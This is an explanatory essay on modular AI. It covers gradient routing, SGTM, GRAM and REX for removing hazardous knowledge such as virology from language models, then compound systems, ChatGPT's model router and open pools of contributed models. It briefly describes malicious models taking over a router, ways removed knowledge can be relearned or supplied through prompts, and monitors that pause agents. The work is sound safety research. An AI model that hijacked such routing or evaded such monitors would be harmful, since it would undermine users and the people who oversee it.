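EMO's training encourages experts to divide by subject, but the router determines what the subjects are. A developer who wants to be able to delete a particular subject, such as virology, can instead set aside some parameters for it before training and confine what the model learns about virology to them. Setting those parameters to zero should then remove most of the model's knowledge of virology and leave the rest intact. FlexOlmo does something similar for data owners, but it needs a separate training run for each expert. Most of the methods below train one model in a single run on all the text.

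The obvious alternative is data filtering, which removes the text on a subject before training. A model can't retain text it never saw, so researchers treat filtering as the standard to match. But someone has to find all the relevant text, and the model learns from whatever they miss. Filtering also produces only one version of the model, so if vaccine researchers need the virology that the public version lacks, the developer has to train a second model.

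### Choosing where a model learns something

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the basic technique. The model processes text as usual during training, but a mask blocks the resulting parameter updates in some parts of the network. The developer can use a different mask for each piece of text, and so control which parts of the network that text changes.

In one experiment with a 303-million-parameter model, the mask restricted gradients to one coordinate of the internal vector in layers 6 to 18 whenever the next word was "California". After training, the words most closely tied to that coordinate included "California", but also "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although only "California" had been routed there. Adding a single number to the coordinate could steer the model towards writing about California.

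Cloud and colleagues then tried to remove virology from a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They routed 20 words and word pieces, such as "virus", "genome" and "vaccine", to 80 feed-forward units in each of the first eight layers, and deleted those units after training. The deletion initially raised the loss more on ordinary web text (by 1.94) than on text about hazardous biology (by 1.69). Brief fine-tuning on web text repaired most of the general damage. After further training on two hazardous documents, the loss on hazardous biology was still 0.18 above its original level, compared with 0.03 for web text. The biology figure was still 0.17 when they excluded the 20 routed words from the calculation, so the deletion had affected more than those words.

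### One training step for three articles

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduced a less disruptive version called selective gradient masking (SGTM). It reserves a few attention heads and feed-forward units in every layer for the unwanted subject, such as biology, and treats each training text in one of three ways.

| Article | Do the marked parameters help with the prediction? | Can they change? | Can the other parameters change? |
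|---|---|---|---|
| Cell division, labelled as biology | Yes | Yes | No |
| Charles Darwin's life, unlabelled | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The city of Astana, labelled as ordinary | No | No | Yes |

The model uses all its parameters to predict the text of the article on cell division. The training program calculates a gradient for every parameter, then sets the gradients of the unmarked parameters to zero, so training on the article changes only the marked ones.

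A biography of Darwin contains some biology, but a classifier might label it as biography. The model would then train on it in the ordinary way and could store its explanation of natural selection anywhere in the network.

For the article on Astana, the program sets the marked parameters to zero before the model makes its predictions. Training on the article then can't change the marked parameters, and it adjusts the others to work without them. This prepares the model for the deletion, when the developer permanently sets the marked parameters to zero.

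SGTM also differs from the original method in where it applies the mask. Cloud and colleagues blocked the gradient partway through the network. This also altered the updates to earlier layers and left some of the weights they wanted to protect open to change. SGTM calculates the complete gradient and discards the unwanted part just before the update. When Shilov and colleagues compared the two on the same task, the original method's final losses were similar to those of a filtered model that had completed only a fifth of its training.

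### Why unlabelled text settles in the marked parameters

Labels are imperfect. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier for hazardous biology that found 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Filtering with it meant discarding more than 8% of the training data.

Cloud and colleagues noticed that routing some of the text on a subject also tends to confine what the model learns from the rest to the marked parameters, an effect they called absorption. Their explanation is that labelled text builds useful features in those parameters, and these features help the model predict similar unlabelled text. The model makes smaller errors on that text, so the other parameters have less to learn from it.

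A simplified example shows the effect. Suppose a marked weight f and an unmarked weight r should add up to 1 for the model to predict a fact correctly, and an unlabelled example changes both by

Δf = Δr = ½(1 − f − r).

If both weights start at zero, each gains 0.5, and half the fact ends up in the unmarked weight. If labelled examples have already raised the marked weight, f, to 0.9, each weight gains only 0.05. Most of the fact is then in the marked weight, even though the unlabelled example could change both.

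Shilov and colleagues tested absorption on a model with 64 million parameters, trained on English children's stories and their Spanish translations. They tried to remove the model's knowledge of Spanish, for which they had set aside one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 feed-forward units in each layer. To imitate a poor classifier, they left some of the Spanish text unlabelled.

When 20% of the Spanish was unlabelled, the model saw 144 million Spanish tokens without any masking. After the deletion, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. Shilov and colleagues call the ratio of these numbers leakage:

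965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.007.

With filtering, leakage is 1 by definition, because the model learns normally from any text that the filter misses. In the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 until more than 40% of the Spanish text was unlabelled. Leakage was higher in smaller models, the smallest of which had 8 million parameters.

The sizes of the updates only partly explain this. Spanish text changed the marked parameters much more than English text did, as absorption would predict, but both languages produced updates of similar size in the unmarked parameters. Shilov and colleagues suspect that the direction of the updates also matters.

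The method made the model somewhat worse at English. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, its final English loss was about the same as that of a filtered model 80% of the way through training.

### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

The Spanish experiment had an unusually clear boundary between what to remove and what to keep. For a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. They identified biology articles with Wikipedia's topic classifier, which assigns topics to whole articles and so misses biology in articles about other things. They treated a random tenth of the other articles as ordinary and left the rest unlabelled.

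They compared SGTM with two filters. The weak filter removed only biology articles, while the strict one also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environmental science. The table shows how much computation an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss, as a percentage of its full training. Since the aim is to remove knowledge of biology and keep the rest, the figure should be low for biology and high for everything else.

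| Method | Biology | Neighbouring subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 5 | 93 | 110 |
| Strict filter | 4 | 33 | 115 |
| SGTM | 1 | 62 | 95 |

The filtered models score above 100 on general knowledge because they were trained on more text about other subjects in the time saved on biology. For general knowledge, using SGTM was equivalent to losing about 5% of the training computation, or 6% by another figure in the paper.

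SGTM removed the most biology and kept more of the neighbouring subjects than the strict filter. But the weak filter removed nearly as much biology with hardly any damage elsewhere. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that filtering might look practical on these figures, but they argue that loss is only a rough guide to dangerous abilities, and that larger models could learn a lot from the few documents a filter misses. This is plausible, but experiments on a model this small can't test it.

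They also measured how much biology text each model needed in further training to match the original model's loss on biology. For comparison, they included representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which scrambles a finished model's internal vectors for unwanted text.

| Method | Biology tokens needed to relearn |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| SGTM | 92 million |
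| Strict filter | 92 million |

Reversing SGTM took 92 million tokens, about two thirds of all the biology text in the Wikipedia corpus. This was seven times as much text as RMU took and matched the strict filter. SGTM's lead over the weak filter came partly from its being a slightly worse model to begin with. Shilov and colleagues found that a weakly filtered model with the same loss on general knowledge relearned biology in about the same time. SGTM recovered faster at the start, however, which suggests that the deletion had removed some of its biology knowledge only superficially.

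Ideally, the model would also be good at biology before the deletion, so that the developer could offer that version to trusted users. With the settings above, it was only as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the computation, probably because so few parameters were allowed to learn from the labelled articles. Looser masking and more marked units raised this figure to 70%, but they also raised the figure after the deletion from 1% to 12%.

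### Several removable subjects in one model

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects. Its method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds a small feed-forward module to every layer for each subject, beside a large core that always runs. GRAM has no router, and the operator decides which modules to switch on for each user.

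Their main model had 800 million parameters and removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Each subject made up 0.25% of the training text. Training on virology text always updated the virology module and updated the core half the time. Updating the core makes the model better at the subject, but more of that knowledge remains after the module is removed. For 20% of the ordinary text, they also switched on a random module so that the core could work with or without it.

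One GRAM model nearly matched five separately filtered models with a fifth of the training computation. Several modules could also run together without interfering with each other, so four modules give 16 possible versions of the model. However, a simpler method, which trains the core without the four subjects and then adds a separate LoRA for each, did about as well in the main comparison. GRAM's modules combined better than the LoRAs, and GRAM also worked better when labels were missing.

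To test the effect of missing labels, Roland and colleagues trained a model with 400 million parameters and left half the training text unlabelled. After removal, an ordinary model would have needed 60% of its training computation to match GRAM on the removed subjects, and 85% to match filtering or the LoRA method. These percentages were calculated differently from those for the Wikipedia model, so the two sets aren't comparable.

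This measure stays high even with perfect filtering. In a test on children's stories, models trained without any stories on a given theme reached 78%, and GRAM reached 77%. A small model predicts a story about aliens mostly from its knowledge of ordinary English, which it can learn from any story.

The gap between wanted and unwanted subjects widened as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and GRAM stayed close to filtering throughout. Roland and colleagues trained only one model at each of the two largest sizes, and at 5 billion GRAM's score on the subject it was meant to keep was anomalous, which they attribute to the settings. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, has not used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it ever will.

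### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

SGTM and GRAM both require training from scratch. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (October 2026), Jin, Ma and colleagues tried to add removable parts to models that had already learned the hazardous material. They called their method REX, for "relocating into removable experts", and used it on three mixture-of-experts models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Intern-S2 and Gemma-4-26B-A4B.

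In every layer, REX finds the eight experts that hazardous text uses most compared with general text. It copies them, then weakens the originals by multiplying them by a factor between 0.3 and 0.7. In the next round of training, hazardous text can change only the copies and the router, and general text can't use the copies. Extra losses train the router to send hazardous text to the copies and keep general text away from them. After this training, the developer deletes the copies.

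"Relocation" overstates what happened in some cases. In four of the six combinations of model and subject, including Qwen3.5 with biology, Jin and colleagues kept the copies frozen during this training. The copies therefore held only what the original experts had already learned, and the method relied on the originals losing it.

The originals retained too much of the knowledge that was meant to be removed. The table shows accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biological knowledge where random guessing scores 25%. The fine-tuning in the last two rows used 250 million tokens of general instructions, with life-science material removed.

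| Model | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| Copies deleted | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
| Copies deleted, then RMU | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| RMU alone, with the same settings | 41.6 | 33.3 | 48.5 |
| After RMU, fine-tuned with the copies, which are then deleted | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |
| After RMU, fine-tuned without the copies | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |

Deleting the copies had a specific effect, since deleting the same number of random experts from Intern-S2 left its score at about 79%. But all three models still scored far above chance, and most of the remaining drop came from RMU, the kind of unlearning that REX was supposed to improve on. Putting the copies back into the cleaned Qwen3.5 raised its score from 32.4% to 80.8%. The copies can evidently supply the missing answers, but this doesn't show that the knowledge is gone from the rest of the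 model.

Jin and colleagues emphasise that REX's removal survives later fine-tuning. Qwen3.5 ended at 42.8%, while a separately tuned version of RMU rose from 44.1% to 78.3%. However, the developer has to fine-tune the model with the copies in place and delete them afterwards, and someone who downloads the public model doesn't have the copies. When Jin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5 without them, its score rose to 63.0%, about where it had been before RMU. This matters because part of their case for the method is that people routinely fine-tune open models after release. They didn't test deliberate retraining on hazardous text, which would presumably restore more.

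The results were better for cybersecurity, where all three models scored about 36% on the corresponding test after fine-tuning without the copies, compared with 51% to 59% for the originals.

### Neighbouring subjects, larger models and choosing in advance

The most basic objection is that useful and dangerous knowledge overlap. Much of what someone needs to know to make a biological weapon is ordinary biology. Cloud and colleagues hoped that gradient routing could isolate a narrower part of a subject than filtering can. The SGTM results give this some support. SGTM kept more medicine and chemistry than the strict filter, but it still lost a good deal of both. After REX and RMU, Qwen3.5's accuracy on the biology and health subjects of MMLU fell from 86.9% to 66.9%, compared with a drop of less than 3 points on the other subjects.

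Another objection is that the evidence on leakage comes from small models. Shilov and colleagues measured it directly only in models of up to 64 million parameters. GRAM's results go up to 5 billion, but those models had complete labels, and the test with missing labels stopped at 400 million. The downward trend in leakage is encouraging, but a larger model also trains on more text and may need fewer examples to learn something dangerous. If a classifier missed a billion tokens of hazardous text, leakage of 0.007 would still be equivalent to 7 million tokens. FlexOlmo's training records can show that no other expert trained on an owner's copy of the data. SGTM has no such record, because unlabelled text can change any parameter.

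Before an expensive training run, developers also have to choose the subjects, collect examples and decide how many parameters to set aside. If a new danger becomes apparent a year later, they can retrain the model or try something like REX, which gives weaker results. The modules are too broad for small corrections. Switching off the virology module to delete one false statement about a virus would remove everything else in it too, so a database is better suited to that task.

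Nobody yet knows how well the separation survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Roland and colleagues list the effects of instruction tuning and reinforcement learning as open questions. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies the technique within reinforcement learning, so that detected bad behaviour updates only a removable adapter. This could help remove bad behaviour, but it doesn't show that a virology module stays separate when the whole model is trained further.

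Finally, a user can put the missing information in the prompt, and a model with a search tool can look it up. Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to be as vulnerable to this as filtering is, and recommend using SGTM alongside other safeguards.

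## Systems assembled from several models and tools

Most AI products combine one or more models with other software, such as search engines, databases and calculators. What a product can do therefore depends on more than its models' weights. For example, a search tool can supply knowledge that developers removed from a model. These products are usually called compound AI systems, a term Zaharia and colleagues introduced in *The Shift from Models to Compound AI Systems* (2024). The survey *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) adopts their definition of a compound AI system as one that tackles AI tasks with several interacting components.

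In these systems, each module is a whole program. The modules mostly exchange text and database records, which people can read, and an engineer can replace one module without changing the weights of another. A module can still come to depend on how another usually behaves, even though the modules look more cleanly separated here than in the other designs.

### One question, five components

Suppose a traveller asks a booking company's assistant, "Can I still cancel my hotel in Astana, and how much would I get back?" The system might handle the question in five steps.

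| Step | Component | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A small language model | This is a cancellation question about the Astana booking |
| 2 | A database tool | The booking: £200, arriving on 10 May |
| 3 | A retriever | The hotel's cancellation rules |
| 4 | A large language model | A draft answer: full refund until 6 p.m. on 8 May |
| 5 | A second language model | The same draft, checked against the rules |

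Developers can't train this whole chain by gradient descent as they would a single network. A database lookup either returns the right booking or it doesn't, so there is no gradient to pass back through it. Developers usually build the parts separately and then connect them.

If each step is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all five are right in

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

of cases. With ten steps, the figure is 60%. For five steps to succeed together 95% of the time, each has to be right about 99% of the time.

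Independence is a strong assumption. A system of five steps that each fail on 5% of requests would succeed 75% of the time if no two steps ever failed on the same request, and 95% of the time if all five always failed on the same requests. Real systems probably fall in between, because a confusing request is likely to cause several components to fail.

The calculation also assumes that no component catches another's mistakes. Suppose the first four steps produce a correct draft 81% of the time, and the checker detects 80% of the wrong drafts, never rejects a right one, and sends each rejected draft back for one fresh attempt. The success rate rises to about 94%. But a second attempt helps only if the first failure was partly due to chance. If the document store holds the hotel's old rules, the system will repeat the mistake.

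### When a better part makes the system worse

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, written by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google in 2015, before large language models existed, argued that learned components erode the boundaries that make ordinary software easy to maintain. The paper summed this up as "changing anything changes everything". A model combines many input signals, so a change in one can alter how much weight the model should give to all the others. The same goes for changes to training settings and the choice of data.

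The correction cascade is a common type of multi-model system. A team that has a model for one problem and needs to solve a slightly different one trains a second model to correct the first one's output. Another team may then add a third. Each addition is quick to build, but the later models learn to correct the particular errors of the earlier ones. Improving the first model can therefore make the final result worse, and the teams may eventually be unable to improve any model on its own.

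The booking assistant shows how this can happen. Suppose one component reads cancellation deadlines from hotels' web pages and, because of a time-zone mistake, reports every deadline from one hotel group as an hour earlier than it is. The next model, trained on this output, has learned to add the hour back. An engineer then installs a better reader without the time-zone mistake. The table covers 1,000 requests, 200 of them about that hotel group, and assumes the next model makes no other errors.

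| | Old reader | New reader |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlines read correctly, hotel group (of 200) | 0 | 200 |
| Deadlines read correctly, other hotels (of 800) | 760 | 776 |
| Reader's accuracy | 76.0% | 97.6% |
| Final answers correct, hotel group (of 200) | 200 | 0 |
| Final answers correct, other hotels (of 800) | 760 | 776 |
| System's accuracy | 96.0% | 77.6% |

The system got worse by more than 18 points even though the reader improved by more than 21. Retraining the second model would bring the system up to 97.6%, but someone would have to know that that model depends on the reader to see that it needs retraining.

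Sculley and colleagues use the term "undeclared consumers" for systems that use a model's output without its owners' knowledge, for example by reading it from a log file. They recommend controlling access and using a frozen copy of a signal until engineers have checked the new version. However, frozen copies go out of date, and someone has to maintain several versions at once.

Replacing models in a majority vote with more accurate ones can make the vote less accurate. Three models that are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, give a correct majority about 90% of the time. Suppose a developer replaces two of them with models that are right 85% of the time but always make the same mistakes as each other. Those two outvote the third whenever it disagrees, so the majority is right only 85% of the time.

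In systems built on language models, much of the dependence between components is in the prompts. An engineer might write "add an hour for this hotel group" into the second model's instructions, with the same effect as putting it in the table. In *Beyond Monolithic Models*, Schuler, Scotti and Mirandola (2026) argue that frameworks for chaining prompts make the steps visible but leave the rules between them informal, which hides the entanglement without removing it. They propose a checkpoint at every boundary, with a declared format for what crosses it, a versioned set of rules and a record of each check. After a change, engineers would have to retest only the affected component and its neighbours.

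This is a design proposal without an experiment. It would help with the deadline example only if the declared format included the time zone, because both the old reader and the new one would pass a check that the field contains a valid time.

Small side effects of this kind also occur in large products. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), the company shortened two of the thinking-time settings for its GPT-5.2 model on 10 January 2026, because users preferred faster answers. The change unintentionally shortened a third setting, Extended, which is meant for hard questions. OpenAI restored it on 4 February.

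Another response is to tune the parts for one another. *Optimas* (2025) notes that components can each be well optimised and still work badly together, since the developer of an early component may not know what input suits a later one. It learns a separate scoring function for each component, designed so that a higher local score goes with a better final result. Developers can then improve one part at a time and run the whole system less often. As with joint training, however, parts become harder to swap safely as they are better tuned to one another.

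### Finding the part that failed

A main argument for dividing a system is that a readable log should make the cause of a failure easier to find. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* They collected failure logs from 127 systems in which several language-model agents work together, and had people mark the agent responsible and the decisive step. The decisive step is the earliest one at which a correct action would have turned the failure into a success.

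Language models then read the logs and tried to find the same agent and step. Although the logs contained every message, the best method named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in only 14.2%. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would presumably do better.

Some failures also can't be traced to a single component. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, treat misalignment between agents, such as one agent withholding information another needs, as one of three main groups of failure, alongside poor system design and weak checking. In the deadline example, an engineer can fix the error by changing the second model or by restoring the old reader, even though the new reader is correct. Replacing one component's output with a known correct answer and running the rest again is a more reliable way to diagnose a failure than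 reading logs. Separate components make this possible, but each test requires another run and someone who knows the correct answer.

### The router in ChatGPT

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI turned ChatGPT's default model into a system of several models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chose between them. The router's choice depended on the conversation's type and complexity, the tools needed, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on signals including when users switched models by hand, which answers they preferred, and whether answers were correct. Smaller versions of both models took over when a user reached a usage limit.

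OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* presents the fast model as the successor to GPT-4o and the reasoning model as the successor to o3. Users had chosen between the two older models in a menu, whereas GPT-5's router chooses between the new ones for them.

GPT-5's switcher failed almost at once. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, a report from the education company deeplearning.ai, lists a malfunctioning switcher among the launch's problems. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the next day that the switcher had been down for part of launch day, which had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". The models behind the switcher had not changed, but users could judge GPT-5 only by the answers they got.

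OpenAI had also withdrawn its older models on the same day. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, found that the loss of GPT-4o was the biggest complaint on Reddit's ChatGPT forum. OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back for paying users and said it had fixed the routing, but people still disagreed about how well the routing worked. One company founder told Fortune (2025) that the product felt like "magic" when the router chose well and "broken" when it didn't. Jiaxuan You, who studies routing at the University of Illinois, told the magazine that he believed the router sometimes sent parts of one query to different models. He couldn't confirm this from outside OpenAI, whose engineers could see how the system divided the work.

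Over the following year, OpenAI gradually withdrew the automatic choice from personal accounts.

| Date | Change in ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| 12 August 2025 | Users can choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking |
| 11 December 2025 | Automatic switching to reasoning ends on the Free plan and on Go, the cheapest paid plan |
| 17 March 2026 | On the higher plans, automatic switching moves to a configuration menu |
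| 14 September 2026 | Automatic switching ends on Plus and Pro, except for safety |

OpenAI said it made the December change "to maximize choice". Gizmodo saw it as a way to cut costs, since free users now get the cheapest model unless they request another. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* gives more weight to users' impatience, because people expect fast software and reasoning models are slow. All three reasons could have contributed.

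By the autumn of 2026, ChatGPT used one model, GPT-6 Sol, for every thinking level from Instant to Extra High and another, GPT-6 Astra, for the Pro option, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. Users of the Plus and Pro plans set the level themselves, and OpenAI warns them that typing "think harder" no longer changes it. OpenAI says the GPT-6.2 update also covers Instant and Thinking but leaves Pro on the older GPT-6 Pro. Automatic switching remains available in some accounts run by companies and universities, and OpenAI still described it as an option for them when GPT-5.5 was current.

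When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it said it planned to merge the fast and reasoning abilities into a single model "in the near future". For ordinary chat, this has largely happened. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6, it wanted a higher setting to feel like the same model taking more time, not like a switch to a model with its own tone. That consistency is harder to achieve with two separately trained models.

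The router was modular in the sense that OpenAI could remove it while both models kept working. OpenAI could also change where the router sent conversations. In the autumn of 2025, the router was sending conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models. In October, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant to handle these conversations equally well and sent them there instead. Users can't take over the remaining safety routing by moving a slider, because OpenAI wants to make that decision itself.

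ChatGPT is still a compound system in other ways. Its voice mode uses a speech model, which can call on GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra when a question needs a search or harder reasoning. GPT-6 Pro can divide a task among several agents, and users can open each finished part to see what the agent did.

### Sixty-one models from different laboratories

OpenAI built all the models behind its router, but Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems*, tried to assemble a system from models that other people had trained for their own purposes. They wrote to 236 researchers, received 61 models, and kept the 32 that did best on a held-out set of questions. They then combined up to 32 of these models using 14 existing methods. The models averaged 5.3 billion parameters. The methods fall into three groups.

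| What the models share | Example |
|---|---|
| Nothing: the system picks a model for each question, or for each stretch of the answer | A router trained on which model answered similar questions best |
| Text | Each model drafts an answer, reads the others' drafts and revises its own |
| Weights | "Model swarms", in which models move through the space of possible weights in search of better scores |

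On 15 tasks, the best systems beat undivided models and conventional mixtures of experts by up to 15.4%, with a 95% confidence interval from 10.1% to 21.1%. They beat Llama 3.1 405B, which has 2.4 times as many parameters as all 32 models together, by 17.2% on average. The comparison models, like the contributed ones, mostly date from 2024, so we can't judge from this result how such a pool would compare with today's best models. Some of the methods also use more computation per question than Llama 3.1 405B does.

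Part of the gain comes from differences among the models. Feng and colleagues built systems of eight models and varied how different the eight were, for instance by using one model eight times or eight distinct models once each. The most varied pools did 13.8% better on average than the least varied. The combined systems also solved more than 15% of the problems that all 32 models had failed alone. The best single model solved less than 4% of them when given 32 attempts.

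Routing was the weak point here too. As the pool grew, picking the right model became harder, and the accuracy of simple routers levelled off or fell. With 32 models, the three best methods all changed the models' weights to adapt the models to one another.

Feng and colleagues point out that each contribution remains a separate model, so its owner can withdraw it and the operator can reassemble the system. With a router, withdrawal is nearly that simple. If the models have trained on one another's answers, however, the remaining ones may have learned from the one that left, and the operator would have to repeat the training without it. The methods that share weights need models with identical architectures, so Feng and colleagues first trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate each contribution. The operator would also have to delete this copy when a contributor leaves.

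The effect of withdrawing a model is also hard to predict. Feng and colleagues define a model's compositional strength as the average drop in the system's score when that model is missing. Across six methods and two tests, they found no consistent link between compositional strength and how well the model did alone, with correlations below 0.18. As with heavily used experts inside a mixture-of-experts model, the only way to measure a model's importance to the system is to remove it.

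An open pool can also admit hostile models. When two of eight models were malicious, the accuracy of a router that chose models by their descriptions fell by up to 73%, because it sent most questions to the malicious ones. Methods that combined answers from the whole pool lost much less accuracy. A contributor who submitted many copies of one model could similarly take over a router.

The project is more centralised than its name suggests. The contributors were all academics, and they took part by agreeing to the use of an existing model. Most of the models derive from a few base models, and Feng and colleagues assembled and ran everything themselves.

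### Many services or one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler extended the case for separate components to AI safety. He described "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each perform a bounded task with limited time and resources. Together they could do anything a general agent could, including the research needed to develop new services. He offered this model in place of the common picture of very advanced AI as a single agent that pursues its own long-term goals.

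The safety benefit is supposed to come from dividing the work among systems. One system can propose a plan, others with different training can look for faults in it, and people can decide whether to carry it out. No component needs a goal beyond its task, or enough control to pursue one. Drexler expected people to keep building agents, but only for bounded jobs.

The main objection to dividing AI into separate services is that integrated agents will outcompete them. Gwern Branwen had already argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that AI "tools", which wait for a person to approve each step, are slower and more expensive than agents that act alone. Agents can also learn faster, on this argument, because they can choose which information to gather and which calculations to run. If so, a company that keeps its services apart for safety will lose customers to one that doesn't.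 Sutton's bitter lesson suggests the same conclusion, since boundaries between services are another structure that people impose in advance.

The main question is how much capability a system loses when its work is divided, and recent products give some support to the view that the loss matters. *AI System to Model Innovation*, a paper from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, suggests watching compound systems for early signs of what the next frontier models will do alone. The GPT-5 router fits this pattern, since a single model now does most of the work that the router used to divide among models. OpenAI also sells something close to the general agent that Drexler thought unnecessary. In September 2026 it introduced "dots", agents powered by GPT-6 Astra that have their own cloud computers and keep working towards a user's goal between conversations.

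Current systems still resemble Drexler's picture in some ways, however. The user decides which apps a dot can reach and what it may do without asking. A separate monitor looks for signs that GPT-6 Astra has misread its instructions and can pause the conversation until the user has reviewed it. OpenAI also confines some specialised models to particular services. Its repository scanner, Codex Security Cloud, gives customers access to Daybreak Blue models only inside that product.

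Developers therefore seem to be combining abilities in one general model while still giving each agent separate permissions. These permissions can limit the damage one agent does, but they provide less protection than Drexler's scheme, in which the system that checks a plan is trained differently from the one that wrote it. If the same model plans, acts and reviews, a flaw in its training can affect all three roles, so the success rates of the steps can no longer be multiplied as if they were independent.

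### Who answers for the result

Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) argue in *Redrawing the AI Map* that when several companies supply the parts of a system, responsibility is often not divided in the same way as the parts. They distinguish between the boundary where a user's task passes from one system to another and the boundary of accountability, which determines who keeps the evidence, reviews the work, signs it off and defends it later. An AI agent that calls on other companies' tools can change where the task is handed over without changing who is accountable for the work.

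Whether accountability can move as well depends on how much work it takes to verify the output and whether another party can take over the responsibility by contract or under professional rules. Text extracted from invoices is easy to check, so a company can buy the extraction as a component. An audit opinion is hard to check, and a named auditor must take responsibility for it. A firm may let an agent collect the documents for an audit, but it will keep the review and the signature to itself. Hydari and Muzaffar support this theory with examples from law, medicine and purchasing, but have not yet tested it on data.

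A Canadian tribunal dealt with a simple version of the question in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for this advice, and the tribunal said this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity. It held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot.

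Hydari and Muzaffar also describe a problem that builds up inside the customer's organisation, which they call rule debt. Suppose a manager at the booking company writes a prompt telling the assistant to waive cancellation fees for travellers who fall ill. The company now has a refund policy with no owner, version history or tests, and it may conflict with the official one. Replacing the assistant could delete the policy without anyone noticing, yet the company would still be accountable to a traveller who had relied on it.
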